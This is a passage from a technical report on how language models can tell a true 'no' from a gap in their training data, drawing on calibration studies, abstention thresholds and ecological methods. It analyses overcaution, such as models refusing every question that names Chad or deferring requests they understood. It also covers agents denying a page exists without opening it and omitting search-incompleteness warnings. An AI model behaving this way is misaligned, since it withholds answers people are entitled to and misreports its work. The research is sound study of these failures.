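The developer also has to set the limit for "too thin". A limit of 5% would suit this pair, but a question about a dangerous drug interaction might need a much lower one. For something as rare as a particle accelerator, the model should still reply "almost certainly not" and give its rarity as the reason.

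### Refusing whenever Chad is named

The main danger of this training is that a model learns to refuse whenever a question names a poor country or a small language. In the survey data, 94 of the 100 towns in southern Chad have the label "too thin", and none in the well-documented region do. A model that gave this answer to every question mentioning Chad would match 94% of the labels there. It might then also refuse questions about the capital, N'Djamena, even when the answers appear many times in its training data. The model would be less useful to people in Chad, but the developer's test results would make it look suitably cautious.

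Models already tend to abstain on unfamiliar names. Brzezinka gave the questions about Polish athletes to Gemma 4 12B, a Google model without a Polish focus. It refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 real but obscure ones and 7 of the 42 who are famous in Poland. The internal signal of familiarity was also weakest for the kinds of names whose fame is mostly local. If training strengthens the tendency to abstain, it will probably do the most harm to answers about people and places that are well known only in their own region.

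Pairs within one country expose the problem. Suppose a test has 100 pairs like the one above. A model that refuses at the name Chad gets every thinly covered case right and every well-covered case wrong. It scores 50% on single questions, but it gets no pair entirely right. Pairs from well-documented countries are useful too:

| Question, with no mention in the corpus | Correct answer | Answer from a model that goes by country |
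|---|---|---|
| Library in a Chadian province with an official list | No | Too thin |
| Library in a Chadian province without one | Too thin | Too thin |
| Library in a Massachusetts town with full local records | No | No |
| A jaw harp player in the same Massachusetts town | Too thin | No |

The last row shows the opposite error. A model that treats all its data about Massachusetts as complete will answer "no" when asked about a hobby that local papers would seldom report.

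For languages, a pair can be the same question about a town in Malawi, written in English and in Chichewa. Both versions should have the same label, because the language of the question doesn't change what the training data contain. A model that answers in English but says "the record is too thin" in Chichewa is giving the wrong reason.

The same pairs can prevent the problem if the developer also trains on them. When half the examples from each country are well covered and half are thinly covered, the country's name no longer predicts the label. To find enough well-covered "no" answers for Chad, the developer may need other subjects with complete official lists, such as international airports or universities. The developer should also keep some provinces and countries out of training, because a model could memorize which provinces have a list without learning to recognize good coverage elsewhere.

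### Looking up coverage instead

A model can learn to adjust its answers to how well its training data cover a subject only if its internal activity reflects that coverage. Familiarity with a town's name is an unreliable sign of coverage, so it may be better to put the information in the prompt. A program could identify the place and subject of a question, look them up in a coverage index, and add a line such as "The training data mention about 15% of known public libraries in this province."

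Models seem to use some explicit hints better than their own internal signals. When Xiao and colleagues added a hint that a question might have a false premise, the share of such questions that Qwen2.5-7B handled correctly in Vietnamese rose from 20% to 44%. In Lao, it rose only from 0.7% to 2%, so a hint may do little in a language where the model performs very badly. Every question in this comparison had a false premise, so the results don't show how often the hint would make a model reject a sound question. A hint about poor coverage in the training data could similarly make a model abstain when it has learned the answer.

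An index is easier to correct than a trained habit. If Chad published a new register of libraries and the developer added it to the training data, the index would need one new figure, while the trained habit could need new labels and more fine-tuning. Users could also see the figure behind an "I can't tell". But an index covers only subjects that someone has measured, whereas a trained model might generalize from libraries to clinics, rightly or wrongly. An index that is too coarse would also make the model refuse by place name again. With one low figure for all of Chad, the model would receive the same warning for N'Djamena as for a remote village.

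The two methods could work together. Min and colleagues found that models make errors in both directions even when the prompt describes a source's coverage, so a model would probably need training to use an index well. The developer could ask the model about the same town twice, changing only the coverage figure in the prompt from 95% to 15%. If the model has no record of a library there, its answer should change from "no" to "too thin to say". If it refuses both times, it is probably reacting to the town's name. This use of a coverage index is also, so far, an inference from ecology.

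## Setting confidence and abstention for thinly documented groups

A developer has to decide how confident a model must be before it answers, whether the model is trained to abstain or is given a coverage figure in its prompt. This is hardest for languages and places with little text, because the model's confidence is less reliable there.

### Confidence outside English

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured the calibration of eight model families in over 100 languages. They used the probability a model gave to its chosen option on multiple-choice questions as its confidence. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of right answers, and averaged the differences. LLaMA3's error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in 14 other languages.

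| Model | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Training on more languages seems to help. Qwen2.5's training text covers 29 languages and Qwen3's covers 119, and the gap in calibration error fell from 5.5 points to 1.6. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text, so the number of languages may not fully explain the improvement. A small gap doesn't imply good calibration, since Olmo3 has almost no gap because it is badly calibrated in English too.

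LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language. If a developer required higher confidence before either model answered in any small language, Aya would give fewer wrong answers, but LLaMA3 would withhold even more correct ones.

LLaMA3 was well calibrated in Yoruba, but its confidence scores were poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.58). Its calibration error was only 8.2%, lower than in French or Spanish, even though it got 27% of the four-option questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing.

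### Harder questions or weaker confidence?

A model's confidence might rank answers poorly in Yoruba because the confidence itself is flawed, or because the questions are harder for the model in Yoruba. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tried to separate these explanations in 16 African languages. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions per language, professionally translated from English. Most results come from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

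Grimbly compared three signals of confidence. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the letter of its chosen option. Verbalized confidence is a percentage the model outputs as text. Self-consistency is the share of ten sampled answers that agree.

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models got only half as many questions right. Verbalized confidence did worse, with AUROCs of 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages. It was also worse calibrated in the African languages, with a calibration error of 56% compared with 43% for token probability. Self-consistency gave results similar to token probability, and taking four times as many samples barely improved it.

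Lower accuracy doesn't by itself lower AUROC. When Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until English accuracy matched African accuracy, the gap stayed the same. The choice of English questions matters a great deal, however:

| Questions compared | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| All African questions, and only the hardest English ones, with accuracy matched | +0.015 |
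| The same hard questions in both | −0.046 |
| All questions, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.191 |

In the second row, the gap disappears because English confidence scores are also unreliable on hard questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Someone who reported only this comparison could conclude that African languages have no special problem.

For the last row, Grimbly ranked the English questions by how often 5,226 other models had got them wrong, divided them into ten equal groups, computed the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. This removes the advantage English gets from confidence being higher on easy questions than on hard ones. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how Grimbly scored difficulty and weighted the groups, so the mix of easy and hard English questions explains only part of the gap.

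The comparison can't show that confidence is weaker in African languages at the same difficulty, because a question that is easy in English may be hard in Wolof. The correlation between a question's accuracy in English and in the African languages was only 0.35. Even in the four easiest groups, the models were 46–56 percentage points less accurate in the African languages. In groups where the two accuracies were close, both were near chance, and confidence was a poor guide to which answers were correct in English and in the African languages.

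The accuracy gap between English and the African languages widened with model size. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. Translating the African questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty, so the rest isn't simply due to the language of the questions.

These are exam questions translated from English, and they don't test local facts. A question in French about a village in Chad instead pairs a well-documented language with a poorly documented place, and neither study shows how much confidence degrades in that case.

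### How many questions can a model safely answer?

Grimbly also calculated the practical effect of poor ranking. Suppose a model answers every question in English and gets 20% wrong. In another language, it could answer only the questions it is most confident about, keeping its error rate on those at or below 20%. The measure is the largest share of questions it could answer this way.

Here are ten invented answers in a thinly documented language, five of them right, in order of confidence:

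| Stated confidence | Recalibrated confidence | Answer | Share wrong if the model stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 62% | Right | 0% |
| 97% | 59% | Wrong | 50% |
| 95% | 57% | Right | 33% |
| 92% | 54% | Right | 25% |
| 90% | 51% | Wrong | 40% |
| 88% | 49% | Wrong | 50% |
| 85% | 46% | Right | 43% |
| 82% | 43% | Wrong | 50% |
| 80% | 41% | Right | 44% |
| 78% | 38% | Wrong | 50% |

The share of wrong answers is within 20% only if the model stops after the first answer, so it can answer only one question in ten. Its AUROC is 0.64. If the five right answers had come first, it could have answered six questions with one mistake.

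In the African languages, the seven models could answer 7.6% of the questions at their English error rates, with a 95% interval of 5.1–10.4%. The figure was highest for Swahili, at about 20%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised the overall figure to 50.8%. Low accuracy therefore accounts for about half of the shortfall from 100%, and poor ranking for the rest.

Recalibration can't raise this figure if it keeps the answers in the same order. In the example, it lowers the average confidence from 89% to 50%, which matches the accuracy. But the second answer is still wrong and ranks above the third. Any threshold on the new numbers selects the same answers as some threshold on the old ones, so the last column doesn't change. Grimbly used Platt scaling, a standard method, to recalibrate each model in each language on half the questions, then tested it on the other half. The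 calibration error fell from 43% to about 5%, while the share of questions the models could answer stayed at 7.5%.

Recalibration is still worth doing because it stops the model from being misleading. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the example would have answered nine of the ten questions before recalibration and got four wrong. After recalibration, it would answer none. This doesn't make the model more useful, which would require a better ranking, from another signal or from more knowledge.

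The 7.6% also depends on hindsight, because Grimbly chose the stopping point after seeing which answers were right. A developer would have to choose the stopping point using one set of questions and then apply it to others.

### Where the estimates stop applying

Recalibrated confidence is reliable only for cases similar to those the developer checked. Ecologists have the same problem with maps that extend far beyond the sampled sites. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) proposed marking an area of applicability, within which a model's measured error should hold.

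Their method starts by putting all the environmental variables, such as rainfall and temperature, on a common scale. It multiplies each by its importance in the model, so that irrelevant differences count for little. It then measures how far a new site is from the most similar training site, in terms of these variables rather than kilometers:

dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training site / average distance between training sites

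An index of 0 means that the new site is identical to a training site. An index above 1 means that the new site is further from its nearest training site than training sites are from each other on average. In one of the paper's examples, the distance to the nearest training site is 114 and the average distance between training sites is 124, so the index is 0.92, which puts the new site outside the area.

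Researchers set the threshold through cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the data and testing a model trained on the rest. For each training site, they calculate the index to the nearest site in a different part. They then discard outliers, which are values above the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The largest remaining value is the threshold because, outliers aside, they have not tested the model on anything less familiar.

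Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated maps of Europe. The error inside the area was close to the cross-validation error on average, and the error outside was much larger. In the map they examined in detail, cross-validation gave an error of 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. *Soil carbon in the world’s tidal marshes* applies the method to a real world map and leaves the places outside the area blank.

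For text, the sites could be towns that a telephone survey has checked for a library. The variables could be each town's population, the number of independent websites that mention it, and the share of its schools and clinics that the corpus mentions. Suppose the average distance between surveyed towns is 2, and their indexes have a 25th percentile of 0.2 and a 75th percentile of 0.4. Values above 0.7 are then outliers, and the threshold is the largest remaining value, say 0.65. A small town at a distance of 0.5 from its nearest match has an index of 0.25, so the survey's error rates should apply to it. They should not apply to a herders' seasonal camp at a distance of 3, which has an index of 1.5.

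Answers outside the area may still be correct, but the developer has no evidence on how often they are wrong, so the model shouldn't attach a probability from the survey to them.

The measured error also depends on how the developer divides the data. If the surveyed towns are in clusters and the division is random, each town will usually have a near neighbor in another part. The measured error will then be low, but the area will include only towns much like those surveyed. Holding back whole provinces gives a higher error that applies more widely. In *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) test a model of plant diversity in South America both ways. It explained 71% of the variation when they divided the sites at random, and 47% when the test sites were about as far from the training sites as the rest of the continent is.

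The index puts a site inside the area even if only a single isolated training site is similar enough, so Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, also count how many training sites are similar enough. In their simulations, predictions with more such sites tended to be more accurate. The index is also much better at marking the area's boundary than at predicting errors inside it. Across the 972 maps, it explained only 21% of the variation in those errors.

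Applying this method to a language model's answers is so far an inference from ecology, though Meyer and Pebesma (2020) noted in an early version of their paper that it isn't restricted to spatial data. The nearest evidence comes from *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), a study of ten models trained to predict their own accuracy. When questions were similar to the training questions, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy, but when questions were unfamiliar, it followed how consistently they gave the same answer. The study measured familiarity by the average distance to the 100 nearest training questions, which is similar to a dissimilarity index.

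Consistent predictions are not a reliable sign of accuracy when a model faces cases unlike its training data. Meyer and Pebesma made their simulated maps with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Disagreement among the trees showed a very different pattern from the true errors, because the trees share the gaps in their training data, as do repeated answers from one language model.

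### One threshold or one for each group

Within the area of applicability, the developer still has to choose how confident the model must be. The simplest choice is one threshold for everyone. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three commercial services that choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. Each service received 1,000 voice-assistant requests, such as asking the time, in each of 51 languages. The service acted on a request if its confidence was at least 90% and otherwise passed it to a person.

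One service, gpt-6-luna, correctly identified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with 98%, 52% and 30% confidence respectively. Only the English request would have cleared the threshold for an automatic reply. Overall, the service handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Even when a service correctly interpreted a request in both English and another language, it handled the English version more often, by 9–12 percentage points on average. Using a single threshold kept the error rate among handled requests to 8% or less in every language, but English speakers received automatic replies more often.

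Setting a separate threshold for each language, so that about 5% of handled requests are wrong, didn't close the gap. English still had 17–19 percentage points more of its requests handled than the average of the other languages. An invented example shows why. Suppose a developer has checked 1,000 answers for each of two groups:

| Model's confidence | Well-documented group: answers, share right | Thinly documented group: answers, share right |
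|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600, 95% | 200, 80% |
| 70% | 200, 80% | 300, 60% |
| 50% | 200, 50% | 500, 40% |

The choice of rule then determines how many questions each group gets answered, and how many of those answers are wrong:

| Rule | Well-documented group: answered, share wrong | Thinly documented group: answered, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% for everyone | 600, 5% | 200, 20% |
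| At most 5% wrong in each group | 600, 5% | 0 |
| At most 20% wrong in each group | 1,000, 17% | 200, 20% |
| About as many answers for each group | 600, 5% | 500, 32% |
| Only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right | 800, 9% | 200, 20% |

No rule gives both groups the same service and the same error rate, because the model knows less about one of them. The last rule seems the most defensible because it holds every answer to the same standard, though it requires a separate calibration for each group. If we instead limit each group's average error to 20%, the well-documented group gets 200 answers that are no more likely to be right than wrong, because its many easy questions keep the average down.

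Calibrating separately for each group requires checked answers from that group, and these are scarcest for the groups that most need calibration. When Yao and colleagues set separate thresholds, the error rate on new requests exceeded the 5% target about half the time. To be 90% sure that a threshold meets the target, a developer needs at least 45 checked answers above it with no mistakes, because 0.95^45 is just under 0.1. If only 7.6% of questions clear the threshold, finding 45 such answers means checking about 590 questions. With 300 checked requests per language, Yao and colleagues could certify a threshold in 63% and 55% of cases for two services. For gpt-6-luna, they could do so in only 18% of cases, even with 500 requests.

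Developers would have less checking to do if they pooled provinces with similar measured coverage instead of treating each country or language as a separate group.

### Whether abstention denies people service

One objection is that abstaining more often for thinly documented groups makes models least useful to people they already serve badly. If a model answers 800 of one group's questions and 200 of another's, it is hard to tell the second group that the model abstains to protect them. Yao and colleagues point out that people may wait longer for a reply when a service passes on their requests. In many places, there may be nobody to pass a request to.

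Some of this abstention is needless. gpt-6-luna understood but still deferred 32% of all Swahili requests, compared with 22% in English. When Yao and colleagues had a small model translate each request into English first, the gap on requests that a service understood in both languages fell from 9–12 points to about 1. Zhou and colleagues found another partial remedy, which uses the series of layers through which a language model processes text. For most languages other than English, confidence taken from layers shortly before the last was better calibrated than confidence taken from the last layer. Neither remedy supplies missing facts, so both would help less with questions about Chadian libraries than with requests for the time.

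Lowering the threshold for poorly served groups would give them more answers, but also more wrong ones. In the example, giving the thinly documented group 500 answers raises its error rate from 20% to 32%. That isn't obviously better service, especially if the answers sound as certain as those given to other groups.

There is a better argument for a lower threshold in some cases. The scoring rule that rewards a right answer with 1 point and penalizes a wrong one with 3 sets the threshold at 75%, on the assumption that abstaining costs nothing. Suppose abstaining costs a person 1 point because they have no one else to ask. Answering is then worthwhile if

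q − 3(1 − q) > −1

where q is the chance that the answer is right. The threshold falls to 50%. In the made-up survey of southern Chad, where "no" was right for 64% of the towns that the corpus didn't link to a library, the model should then say "probably not". This argument depends on what the person stands to lose, which a developer would have to find out by asking. It would fail for a question about a drug dose.

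Abstention can also raise accuracy less for the worst-served group than for others, or even lower it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. When models judging whether one sentence follows from another skipped the half of cases with the lowest confidence, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. When models identified hair color in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as they skipped more cases.

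A model can be confidently wrong about one group when it relies on a shortcut that fails for that group. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed. A confidence threshold doesn't remove these errors because it only filters out low-confidence answers. Similarly, a model that has learned that remote towns have no libraries would confidently give the wrong answer about a remote town that has one, and raising the threshold would not remove that answer.

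Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group after they trained models to perform about equally well on all groups. That training required knowing each example's group, and using it to address a coverage gap would usually also require new text. Records of abstention can help identify what text to collect by showing which of people's questions the model can't answer. Meyer and Pebesma similarly suggest using the dissimilarity index to choose where to sample next. Both methods answer the objection only if someone then collects the data.

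In the meantime, developers should publish, for each group, the share of questions the model answers and the share of those answers that are wrong. An average over all users would hide that the model rarely answers questions about some groups or is often wrong when it does.

### What to say in place of a refusal

A model that can't answer a question can often give useful information about it. The "I can't tell" reply in the training pair already mentions that most of the province's libraries are missing from the records, and puts the chance of a library at roughly one in three. For the town in southern Chad, the model could add, "The records I learned from include the town's census entry and some reports on flooding. Staff at the town hall would know."

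Each part of that reply needs a reliable source. The description of the records should come from a coverage index or a search of the training data, because a model can't list from memory which documents it learned from. The estimate of one in three should come from the survey. A percentage supplied by the model itself would be verbalized confidence, the signal that did worst in Grimbly's tests. The person or office to ask should come from a list the developer has checked, because a model could invent a plausible office or telephone number.

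For the herders' camp outside the area of applicability, the model should leave out the estimate and say, "I have almost no records about camps like this, and nothing comparable to judge from. A herders' association in the region may know." For cases in between, the model could use Schumacher and colleagues' count to describe its evidence, as in "This estimate rests on only three similar towns."

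For some questions, the model can give a useful partial answer. If someone asks which towns in the province have libraries, the model can name the ones in its training data and add that these are probably only about 15% of the total. That is more helpful than a refusal and less misleading than a bare list, which would look complete.

The wording needs testing with the people who will read it. Grimbly cites studies in five languages that found models often express high certainty when they are wrong, and that people rely heavily on these expressions of certainty. None of the studies tested replies that describe gaps in the training data. A developer would have to check whether readers in southern Chad understand "roughly one in three" as intended in French, Arabic and local languages, and whether the town hall can give them the answer.

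## Testing whether a model tells the two kinds of absence apart

A model that often replies "I can't tell" may have learned where its training data are thin, or it may just tend not to answer. To distinguish these, a test must include both questions whose correct answer is "no" and similar questions for which the evidence is too thin to tell. So far, researchers have mostly run such tests on evidence in the prompt, not on gaps in training data.

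### The same facts with different coverage

The most direct test is CROWN-QA, the benchmark in which Min and colleagues described one list of conference papers in several ways. Every question is about something the evidence does not mention. The right answer is "no" if the evidence is complete for the scope of the question, and "unknown" if it isn't. A model can therefore err by answering "no" without support (over-closure) or "unknown" needlessly (under-closure).

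The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of invented examples on subjects such as student records, grant rules and drug warnings. Both examples in a pair have the same question and facts, and only the description of the source changes. One question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the evidence lists three other titles. The answer is "no" in the version where these titles come from the conference's "master index", and "unknown" in the version where they come from its "highlights digest".

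In half of the pairs, the incomplete version is partial, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete within a scope too narrow for the question, like an index of main-track papers when the question covers every track. Some descriptions state their coverage directly, while others paraphrase it or leave the model to infer it from the type of source. Still others mention a complete source without showing that the listed facts cover the question.

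Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models. These are the results when the prompt didn't explain when "no" is justified:

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 23% |

The table reports over-closure as a share of the questions whose right answer is "unknown", and under-closure as a share of those whose right answer is "no". The last column is the hardest to do well on by accident. A model that always answers "no" gets half the single questions right but no complete pairs, and one that guesses randomly gets 25% of pairs right.

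### Mistaking a digest for an index

The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that the evidence was partial. With the four main prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" in only 0–28% of these cases, compared with 82–100% correct "no" answers for the matching complete sources. They did badly on all four types of partial source: activity feeds, update bulletins, highlights digests and briefing summaries.

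Ambiguity in such names is unlikely to explain most of the errors. People might well disagree about an update bulletin, but a highlights digest is a selection almost by definition. Min and colleagues derived the right answers from how they built the examples rather than from independent human judgments, although they inspected a sample by hand.

The second part of the benchmark has 1,599 examples from real documents, in 533 sets of three. Some come from the proceedings of conferences on language processing and the rest from American drug labels. For the proceedings, the evidence was the full list of titles from two collections, the full list from only one of them, or some of the titles from both. With a prompt that explained the rule and told the models to reason step by step, the shares of right answers were:

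| Model | Both full lists ("no") | One full list ("unknown") | Some titles from both ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 94% | 3% |

The drug labels gave a different result. Their opening summary states that it leaves out some of the information needed to use the drug. With the same prompt, the models correctly answered "unknown" to 85–100% of the questions based on that summary. They could allow for incomplete evidence when the text included such a statement, but a training corpus almost never includes one.

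### Why prompting mostly moved the errors

Better prompts did help overall. Explaining when "no" is justified raised accuracy for all three models, and step-by-step reasoning raised it further, to 84–90%. But many changes reduced one kind of error by increasing the other, as these results for Qwen3.5-9B show:

| Prompt | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
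| Rule only | 27% | 13% | 60% |
| Rule, and "unknown" when in doubt | 13% | 31% | 57% |
| Rule, and a second look at the answer | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| Rule, and step-by-step reasoning | 28% | 4% | 68% |

This is probably because a call for caution makes a model less likely to answer "no" but doesn't help it distinguish a digest from an index. When Qwen reviewed its answers, its accuracy rose from 20% to 58% on the digest-like cases but fell from 90% to 54% on the matching complete sources. Reasoning, by contrast, helped Qwen and Haiku mainly when the evidence was complete, and made both slightly worse on the digest-like cases. Only Gemma improved on every type of question.

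Min and colleagues also had the models write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence was sufficient. When the final judgment was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (45–72% of errors). This fits the explanation above, although what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

A developer who counts only wrong denials would rate the second look the best of these prompts, even though it got the fewest pairs right.

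### Results on larger models

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) reports a similar test on six models, some of them much larger. One example states that a software service passed its tests, and that a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. It omits whether this service has approval. The prompt then gives one of three rules: missing facts are unknown, missing facts are false, or missing facts are false only for certain listed properties.

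The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each under all three rules. In 192 of them, the right answer depends on the rule:

| Model | All questions right | Rule-dependent scenarios with all three answers right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% |

A program that treats every missing fact the same way, whatever the rule, answers 70% of all questions correctly but gets none of the rule-dependent scenarios right.

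DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly erred towards under-closure. When the prompt listed a property as complete, they correctly treated a missing fact about it as false only 62% and 57% of the time. The error also affected their decisions in a version of the test where they had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. Both asked for more in over 20% of the cases where the record already justified a denial.

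Over-closure was the main problem in CROWN-QA and under-closure in ClosureBench, perhaps because ClosureBench states completeness outright and CROWN-QA often leaves the model to infer it. A developer shouldn't assume that a model will err in the same direction on every task. Neither study tested the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

*MExAS* (2026) provides some evidence on how stronger models report their own searches. It examined the final messages of AI agents after exhaustive searches of document collections. The agent mentioned that its search might be incomplete in 16 of 200 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, and in 72 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 5.5. These counts measure disclosure, and a model could omit the warning and still judge coverage well.

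An agent can also deny that something exists without looking in the obvious place. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the records of a simulated company and 39 questions about whether something had happened. In one case, the model denied that a page existed without ever opening it. Two other language models, which were given the answer but not the records, scored it 0.85 and 0.9 out of 1. Across the 39 questions, DeepSeek's answers scored 0.36 on average when it could search and 0.49 when it couldn't. The test is small and simulated, but it is a good reason to check an agent's search log as well as its answer.

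### What these tests leave open about training data

Models taking CROWN-QA are instructed to use only the evidence in the prompt, so a perfect score would not show that a model can recognize gaps in its training data. Without such evidence, a model has to judge from what it learned whether its training data would have mentioned a library in a given town if one existed. CROWN-QA also has no questions whose answer is "yes", so it can't show whether a cautious model has stopped giving answers it knows.

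The poor results on digests are still discouraging. If a model treats a highlights digest as complete even with the digest's name in the prompt, it may well treat its training data as complete too. But that is a guess, because the two tasks could depend on different abilities.

Jung and Gonen's invented names test what a model has learned. Models abstained in much the same ways for invented things as for rare real ones, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes of replies) to 1 (completely different mixes), the typical difference between invented and rare things was 0.09, compared with 0.43 between invented and common things.

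### Finding what someone removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a different skill. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both overlooking removed lines and wrongly reporting lines as removed.

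Three of the models found inserted lines far more easily than removed ones. They scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code for inserted lines, and 57% lower on average for removed lines. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links pieces of text to each other, has nothing to link to where a line is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 36% on average, which supports their explanation.

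Those scores are now dated. The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* also covers 14 models and gives the same top scores. More recently, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check AI-written notes against transcripts of medical consultations. Given a flawed note and a correct one, the models scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time if it added or altered facts, but only 50–63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, if it left a fact out.

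Rewording the prompt didn't solve this. Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the most sensitive method caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

In both studies, the model has the full original and must detect that something is missing. In CROWN-QA, the absence is obvious and the model must interpret it, so a model could be excellent at one task and poor at the other. Nobody has a full original to compare with a training corpus, but the checklist method might still work. A developer could ask a model about a town's schools, clinics and markets one by one and count how many it can describe, instead of asking whether its knowledge of the town has gaps. This use of the target-group idea is untested.

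### When the benchmark has the same gaps as the corpus

Like the held-back records of Canadian vertebrates, a benchmark can favor the wrong model. Phillips and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by scoring the same species models in two ways. The scores below are AUROCs for the program Maxent, averaged over 226 species:

| Test | Random background | Target-group background |
|---|---|---|
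| Sites with the species against sites where surveyors didn't find it | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Sites with the species against random sites | 0.820 | 0.717 |

With random sites in place of real absences, the correction for uneven searching seemed to do serious harm.

This is because the test surveys mostly covered the same kinds of places as the original records. An uncorrected model learns partly where people go, so it gives those places high scores. Most random sites are elsewhere, so the model ranks the species' sites above them even if it has learned little about the species. The corrected model loses this advantage. With real absences, both sets of test sites come from the surveyed places, so having learned where people go helps a model much less.

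The same thing could happen with libraries. In the made-up survey of 100 towns in southern Chad, 40 have a library and the corpus mentions 6 of them. Suppose a benchmark counts a library as real only if the corpus mentions it. When asked whether each town has a library, one model answers yes for those 6 towns and no for the other 94. A second model has also learned of 20 of the other 34 libraries from a separate archive, so it answers yes for 26 towns and no for 74.

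| Model | Score on the corpus-based benchmark | Score against the telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the 6 libraries in the corpus | 100% | 66% |
| Also knows 20 others | 80% | 86% |

The benchmark penalizes the second model for every extra library it knows. A developer who relied on the benchmark would choose the worse model and might then train it towards more over-closure.

Some existing tests carry a similar risk. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) tests research agents partly on whether they conclude that a report doesn't exist after a broad search finds no reference to it. The aim, which is reasonable, is to stop agents from inventing a report because the user's question implies that there is one. The conclusion would usually be right for a large company's annual report, but if the report were by a Chadian town council, the same scoring would reward over-closure.

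Testing on real absences doesn't solve every problem. For two groups of Australian plants, the test sites were least like the places collectors had visited, and the correction barely changed the average score. A test confined to well-documented towns could similarly be a poor measure of how a model does elsewhere, even if every answer in it is correct.

### Holding out whole regions and languages

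Ecologists deal with this through spatially blocked cross-validation, which divides the map into large areas and holds out one whole area at a time. When they divide sites at random instead, a model can do well by repeating what it learned about a test site's near neighbors.

Suppose a developer surveys ten provinces. In five of them, 90% of towns have a library, and in the other five, 10% do. A model that only memorizes the usual answer for each province will answer correctly for about 90% of towns in a random test. Holding out one province at a time would expose this, because the model would have no memorized answer for the held-out province and would be right about half the time.

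For language models, the blocks could be whole regions or languages. All versions of a question should stay in the same block, so that a model doesn't train on a question in French and then face its Arabic translation in the test. Towns that depend on the same few websites should also stay together. Holding out regions shows whether a model can recognize thin coverage in a place it wasn't trained on, and holding out languages shows whether it can still do so when the question is in a held-out language such as Chichewa.

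A developer holds out examples that would otherwise be used to teach abstention or to set confidence thresholds. Removing a region from the original training text would require training a new model and would create the gap that the developer wants to measure.

Blocking can also be too strict. If the model will only answer questions about the ten surveyed provinces, a random test gives the more relevant error rate. With only ten blocks, one unusual province can shift the average a lot, so the developer should report the results for each block separately. The case for using blocks to test abstention is so far inferred from ecology.

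### A test with four groups of questions

A test of training data needs to vary both the truth and the coverage. A simple version has 400 questions in four equal groups:

| | The thing exists | The thing does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Thick record | 100 questions, answer "yes" | 100 questions, answer "no" |
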